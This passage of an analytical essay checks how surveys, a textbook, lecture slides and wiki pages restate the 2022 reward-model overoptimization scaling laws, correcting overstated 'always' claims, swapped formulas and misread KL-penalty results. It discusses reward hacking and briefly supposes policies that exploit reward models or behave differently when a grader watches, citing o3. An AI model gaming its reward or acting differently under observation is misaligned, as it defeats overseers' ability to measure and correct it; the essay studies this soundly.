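Someone could quote the paper accurately and still come away with a stronger claim than the abstract's, because the introduction and discussion are worded more strongly. In the introduction, the paper says that too much optimization "eventually hinders the true objective", which implies that harm is inevitable if optimization continues. The discussion adds that the β term leads to an unbounded loss of utility in the limit of optimization. The fitted formulas do fall without bound for any positive β, but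 no run came near that limit of optimization.

Research papers, a survey, a textbook and several anonymous web pages restate the result. These few examples can show how restatements change the result, but not how common each change is.

### From "can" to "always"

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that too much training against a flawed scoring system "will eventually" lower a model's actual quality while raising its scores. They add that this "proves Goodhart's law" and call it "a structural guarantee when optimizing compressed objectives".

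Gao and colleagues showed that optimizing a flawed proxy can eventually lower the true reward, but they tested proxies for only one gold model, so their experiment cannot show that this always happens. The stronger claim is also false, because optimizing a proxy with independent, normally distributed error keeps raising the true reward. Restating the result as a guarantee could mislead a developer into thinking there is little point in finding out what kind of errors a particular proxy makes.

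The survey gives its own theory a more cautious name, the "Proxy Compression Hypothesis". According to this theory, reward hacking arises when developers reduce complex human goals to a simple score, train a policy hard against that score, and let the policy and its evaluator adapt to each other. Wang and colleagues write elsewhere in the same section that the 2022 scaling laws give the theory "empirical grounding", which is a fairer description than proof.

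The survey also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues on best-of-n and similar methods, and describes it as showing that an initial improvement followed by a decline is "inevitable for a broad class of such methods". Any such theorem must assume something about the proxy, since best-of-n sampling with independent normal error produces no decline. The survey doesn't state this assumption, so readers can't tell whether the theorem applies to a given reward model.

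*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) restates the hypothesis more carefully: "Compression is not, by itself, proof that hacking must occur". A single number can rank responses perfectly for a particular task. Hacking requires a score that omits or misjudges something and an optimizer that can exploit the mistake. The optimizer doesn't have to understand the mistake, because keeping high-scoring outputs can be enough to make a rare error common.

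Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), usually called the RLHF Book, has a chapter on over-optimization. The current web version, *Over-Optimization*, opens by calling over-optimization common and later describes it as "fundamental and unavoidable with RLHF". An earlier web version, *Over Optimization*, uses the same phrase.

Whether over-optimization is unavoidable depends on which of the chapter's two definitions applies. One is a mismatch between the training metric and the evaluations that matter, and some mismatch is close to unavoidable with any learned reward model. The other requires the true objective to improve and then get worse. The sentence about unavoidability directly follows Anthropic's experiment with two reward models trained on separate halves of the data, which reported a gap. A reader who has just seen the chapter's sketch of a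 rising and falling curve will probably take "unavoidable" to mean the fall.

The chapter's reason is that a learned reward model is a "soft" signal, unlike the reward functions of traditional reinforcement learning, which are meant to capture the task fully. But a learned signal is neither necessary nor sufficient for a decline. Karwowski and colleagues used fixed reward functions with no learning error and still saw the true reward drop in about a fifth of cases, and learned proxies can improve a policy throughout the range researchers test.

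The slides for Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from 2026, have a still shorter version: "Optimizing a proxy hard enough always breaks it." Strictly, this describes the proxy, not the quality of the responses. With normally distributed error, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward collapses among top-scoring responses even as those responses get better, so one could say that optimization has broken the proxy in Goodhart's original sense. "Always" is still too strong, because El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a case in which the correlation among top scores approaches 1. The next lines of the slide call over-optimization "common", which the evidence supports much better.

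An anonymous lesson for AI engineers, *Reward Hacking and Goodhart's Law*, makes the strongest claims. It is also undated, but must be from April 2026 or later because it cites the survey by Wang and colleagues. Its account of the 2022 experiment reads "Every curve rises, peaks, and falls", and then "The fall is inevitable." The first sentence overstates the results for the larger proxies, whose best-of-n curves came closest to levelling off within the measured range, and the second presents a pattern in the data as a law.

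The lesson also includes a simulation in which students are supposed to reproduce the rise and fall. The gold reward is a linear function of some features, the policy is the mean of a normal distribution over those features, and training raises the score of a proxy fitted to noisy data. If the proxy is also linear and training follows its slope without a KL penalty, the policy moves in a straight line and each unit of movement changes the gold reward by the same amount, so the reward can't rise and then fall. For example, if the gold reward is x + y and the proxy is x + 0.5y, training raises y by half as much as x, and the gold reward goes up by 1.5 for every unit of x. Unless the program differs from its description, the exercise is a small counterexample to the lesson's claim.

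The lesson also omits a condition from Kwa and colleagues' theorem about heavy-tailed error. According to the lesson, any bounded measurement of an unbounded world has heavy-tailed error, which would make the danger almost universal. But if the true reward is normally distributed and the measurement is accurate up to some cap, the error is the amount by which the true reward exceeds the cap, and its tail is as thin as the normal distribution's. Kwa and colleagues actually recommend a bounded reward as one remedy.

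The lesson also describes the dangerous policy as putting all its probability on the exploitative responses, whereas the proof depends on the policy producing them very rarely. In the power-law example with t = 1,000,000, a policy that always produced them would have a KL divergence of about 41 nats instead of almost zero, which a KL penalty would strongly discourage.

Not all shortening misleads readers. Kwa and colleagues summarize overoptimization by writing that optimizing for a proxy "decreases performance according to the true objective", without the qualification "too much". On its own this would be wrong, since moderate optimization usually helps. But they immediately ask when a misspecified reward still leads to good outcomes, and then prove that it can, so their readers are unlikely to conclude that every proxy fails. They also credit the 2022 paper with introducing the concept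 of overoptimization, although its abstract already describes the effect as "frequently observed", but this affects only who gets the credit.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* contains several versions of the claim. In the introduction, Aouad and colleagues write that beyond a certain KL, performance "stalled or decreased". This is weaker than the original caption, in which the gold reward increases and later decreases, but it reasonably describes the curves for large proxies. In their review of related work, they write that the gold reward rises and then "declines". When setting up their model, they write that raising the proxy reward "eventually drives expected gold reward downward" because the proxy is imperfect. This last version has the same flaw as the survey's guarantee, but it barely affects the paper's results, because the theorems concern the largest possible gain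 and don't depend on a decline.

### From a gold model to human preference

In their introduction, Kwa and colleagues cite the 2022 experiment as evidence that performance on the "true utility" starts to decrease when KL grows too large. The score that decreased in that experiment came from a 6-billion-parameter reward model. Treating this score as true utility does not affect their theorems, which start from a mathematically defined true reward and do not depend on the experiment.

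*Reward Modeling*, an anonymous explainer, says the setup uses a gold-standard "oracle" reward model "(or human evaluations)" to represent true quality. The curves include no human evaluations. The parenthesis obscures what Gao and colleagues consider the main limitation, that the gold model's labels may differ from what people want. This matters to readers who want to know how people would judge an optimized model. A developer who believed that human raters had confirmed the curves might see no need to collect human ratings before choosing when to stop optimizing.

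In their survey, Wang and colleagues make the same substitution when they describe a different experiment. They write that Wolf and colleagues retrained reward models "with updated human feedback", although a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied every new label. They also write that the gains from retraining "inherently diminish", but the experiment showed gains levelling off after about three rounds with one set of models. Feedback from people who notice new faults as they appear might produce different results.

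Aouad and colleagues correctly describe the 2022 setup as synthetic. But their abstract calls their own arrangement "a real-world annotation setup", although a 70-billion-parameter gold model supplied all of its labels. The body of the paper describes the gold model openly, but many readers will stop at the abstract.

In the RLHF Book, Lambert defines reward over-optimization as an eventual fall in actual quality, measured by "held-out evaluations or human judgment". Quality as judged by people did fall in the 2020 summarization experiment, so the definition describes a real effect. But the chapter's quantitative discussion draws mainly on the 2022 curves and Anthropic's split-data experiment, and its chart of the Anthropic experiment shows the scores of two reward models. A reader could easily assume that human judges had observed the effect in both.

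In his lecture slides, he describes the gold-model setup accurately and warns that training proxies on a gold model's labels adds another approximation, so that real models "diverge slightly differently". The warning is right, but "slightly" is a guess, since few researchers have compared gold scores with human judgments.

The engineering lesson misstates where the proxies' training labels came from. According to the lesson, the researchers trained the gold model on 100,000 labels, then trained the proxies on subsets of 1,000 to 30,000 of the same labels. In the experiment, the gold model supplied the labels used to train the proxies.

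This error changes what the experiment would show. In the lesson's version, the gold model is a proxy trained on more data, which makes the experiment resemble Anthropic's held-out test. If the two models disagreed, at least one would be wrong, but the disagreement wouldn't show which. In the real design, the proxy is wrong by definition when they disagree. The lesson also suggests that the proxies fail only for lack of data, but the main chart varies their size and keeps the amount of data fixed.

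### One formula in place of two

Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to best-of-n sampling and another to reinforcement learning, but several restatements include only one of them. The table shows each version in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence.

| Source | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | αd − βd² | αd − βd log d |
| Aouad and colleagues | Rises like d, then declines | Same description |
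| *Reward Modeling* | αd − βd² | αd − βd² |
| *Reward Hacking and Goodhart's Law* | αd − βd² | αd − βd² |
| AgentWiki's *Reward Overoptimization* | αd − βd² | αd − βd² |

AgentWiki describes itself as a knowledge base for AI agents, and the footer of its article on overoptimization credits the last edit to "agent". The article gives the same formula twice, under separate headings for the two methods, and derives a single stopping rule from it, which puts the peak at a KL of (α/2β)².

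An invented example shows how this can mislead a developer. Suppose that reinforcement learning follows the logarithmic formula with α = 1 and β = 0.4, and that the developer has measured the gold reward at 1 and 4 nats. The best-of-n formula also fits both points exactly, with coefficients of about 1.28 and 0.28.

| KL (nats) | Actual gold reward | Best-of-n formula fitted at 1 and 4 nats |
|---|---|---|
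| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 5.3 | 1.53 | 1.47 |
| 9 | 1.68 | 1.34 |
| 20 | 1.79 | 0.17 |

A developer using the wrong formula would stop at 5.3 nats and give up about 14% of the available gold reward. The formula also predicts that nearly all the improvement will have vanished by 20 nats, where the actual curve peaks. The choice of formula would matter less with measurements along the whole curve. Rafailov and colleagues found that a quadratic in d fitted their direct-preference results about as well as the logarithmic formula. The danger comes from extrapolating from light optimization, which is the main reason to have a formula.

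AgentWiki's sample code shows how easily a formula shared by reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling can be used without regard to either method. Its invented coefficients put the peak for a small reward model at about 156 nats. Reinforcement learning could move a policy that far, but best-of-n sampling would need roughly 10⁶⁸ responses per prompt.

The AgentWiki article also recommends best-of-n over reinforcement learning when KL is limited, and describes reinforcement learning as more prone to overoptimization because it uses more KL. Gao and colleagues concluded almost the opposite, that KL is a poor way to compare the two methods. The article's advice depends on treating KL, the horizontal axis of the curves, as if it meant the same thing for both.

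The explainer *Reward Modeling* uses d for KL itself, so it writes the formula as a√d − bd. This is equivalent to the paper's best-of-n formula, but putting the paper's d into the explainer's version would give the wrong answer. The explainer is right that better reward models allow more optimization before the decline.

Aouad and colleagues write that performance first rises like the square root of KL, without distinguishing between the two optimizers. The best-of-n formula approaches a square-root law at very small distances, where the βd² term is negligible, but the logarithmic formula for reinforcement learning never does, because its slope keeps growing as d approaches zero. The omission hardly affects their conclusions, since their experiments use best-of-n and a reweighting method, and their main subject is the amount of preference data.

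They overstate their result, though, when they write that their bounds "explain precisely the √K scaling law" found in 2022, where K is the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues did not find a pure square-root law for either method. With the best-of-n formula and the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2, going from 1 to 4 nats raises the gold reward by 50%, whereas a square-root law would double it. The bounds explain the leading term of the best-of-n formula, but not the bend or the decline in the curve.

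The survey and the engineering lesson also misstate what the formulas describe. According to the survey, Gao and colleagues showed that the gap between proxy and true reward grows in a way that "follows predictable functional forms". The lesson sets students the goal of describing the mean proxy–gold gap as a function of KL. But the published formulas describe only the gold reward. Predicting the gap also requires a formula for the proxy reward, and Gao and colleagues never found a satisfactory one.

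The lesson supplies the missing formula for the proxy reward, using a second parabola. A parabola that bends downwards has to peak, and the lesson says that both scores do. But the proxy score can't fall under best-of-n sampling, and a few sentences later the lesson itself describes it as still rising while the gold reward is below its starting value. A developer who used this formula to estimate the gap would underestimate it at large distances, as Gao and colleagues did when they extrapolated similar fits.

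### KL penalties and larger policies

Lambert's RLHF Book makes a practical claim that conflicts with the original result. The current chapter says that a higher KL penalty in reinforcement learning "will reduce over-optimization at a given KL distance", though it may take more training steps to reach that distance. The earlier version made the same claim, and neither version cites a source for it.

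In the 2022 experiments, the penalty made no measurable difference to gold reward at a fixed KL distance, and it widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. It therefore didn't measurably reduce over-optimization in the first sense, a loss of gold reward, and made it worse in the second, the proxy–gold gap. A developer who followed the chapter would raise the penalty, wait longer for the policy to reach the same KL, and expect a better policy than the experiments support. The need for extra training steps does match what leogao later reported.

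The chapter's claim could still be right in some setups, since Gao and colleagues warned that other training settings might change their result. They also observed, without knowing why, that PPO's built-in limit on each update seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty did, which gives the claim some support.

AgentWiki reports this result more accurately than the textbook does. Its article correctly says that KL penalties do not meaningfully shift "the gold reward frontier", but omits the warning that this may depend on the settings. The engineering lesson instead claims that Gao and colleagues showed that KL regularization softens the collapse without preventing it. *Reward Modeling* describes the KL penalty in PPO as "directly motivated by" the 2022 scaling law, but the summarization team was already using such a penalty in 2020, and the RLHF Book traces the idea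 to 2017 work on dialogue agents. This error would not change how anyone trains a model, but it wrongly implies that the paper provided experimental support for the penalty.

The textbook also lists bigger policies among the ways to mitigate over-optimization, because they have more room to increase reward while keeping KL small. A footnote by Gao and colleagues gives this some support. Their 6-billion-parameter policy had moved less far in KL than the 1.2-billion-parameter one after the same number of training steps, so a larger policy might take longer to reach its peak. But both policies peaked at almost the same KL, so a bigger policy doesn't let a developer who tracks KL go any further before the peak.

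The survey errs in the other direction. Wang and colleagues propose their hypothesis partly to explain "why reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter". They cite other evidence for that claim, including a study in which larger models were more sycophantic. But their discussion of overoptimization leaves out the 2022 paper's comparison of policy sizes, which is its most relevant result and doesn't support the claim. Two policy sizes are too few to refute it, but the survey could have mentioned the comparison, especially since it calls the decline a guarantee.

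### Interpretations that become findings

Gao and colleagues suggested that α reflects regressional Goodhart and that β mostly reflects extremal Goodhart. AgentWiki instead assigns the regressional variant to β. It also introduces its list by saying that the paper maps its findings to the four variants, as though the experiments had established that mapping.

Swapping the Greek letter changes the advice. In the original interpretation, periodic retraining on fresh comparisons should reduce β. If β measured ordinary noise instead, a developer might try to remove the decline by averaging repeated labels for ordinary responses, which would do little to fix a proxy that fails on responses unlike any in its training data. The article also contradicts the theory behind the mapping, because the noise that Gao and colleagues analysed as regressional can't make the gold reward fall.

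The change is larger for adversarial Goodhart. Gao and colleagues explicitly set this effect aside and did not expect their experiments to capture it, but two restatements make it one of the main explanations for overoptimization. AgentWiki's article describes a policy that "actively attacks" weaknesses in the reward model, and calls this the variant most relevant to reinforcement learning. The engineering lesson lists "extremal + adversarial" as the dominant modes in RLHF.

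The confusion probably comes from the everyday sense of "exploit", which makes it natural to describe reinforcement learning as attacking a reward model when it finds and amplifies the model's errors. Manheim and Garrabrant define the adversarial variant as requiring an agent with its own aims, and an algorithm can raise the probability of high-scoring text without having any. A developer who expects the extremal variant would gather comparisons on unusual responses, while one who expects an adversary would also worry about whether the policy behaves differently when it believes a grader is watching.

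Experiments on reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3 give some reason for that worry, so the lesson may describe some current models better than it describes the 2022 ones. But the old curves don't support the diagnosis, and presenting the two together wrongly implies that they do.
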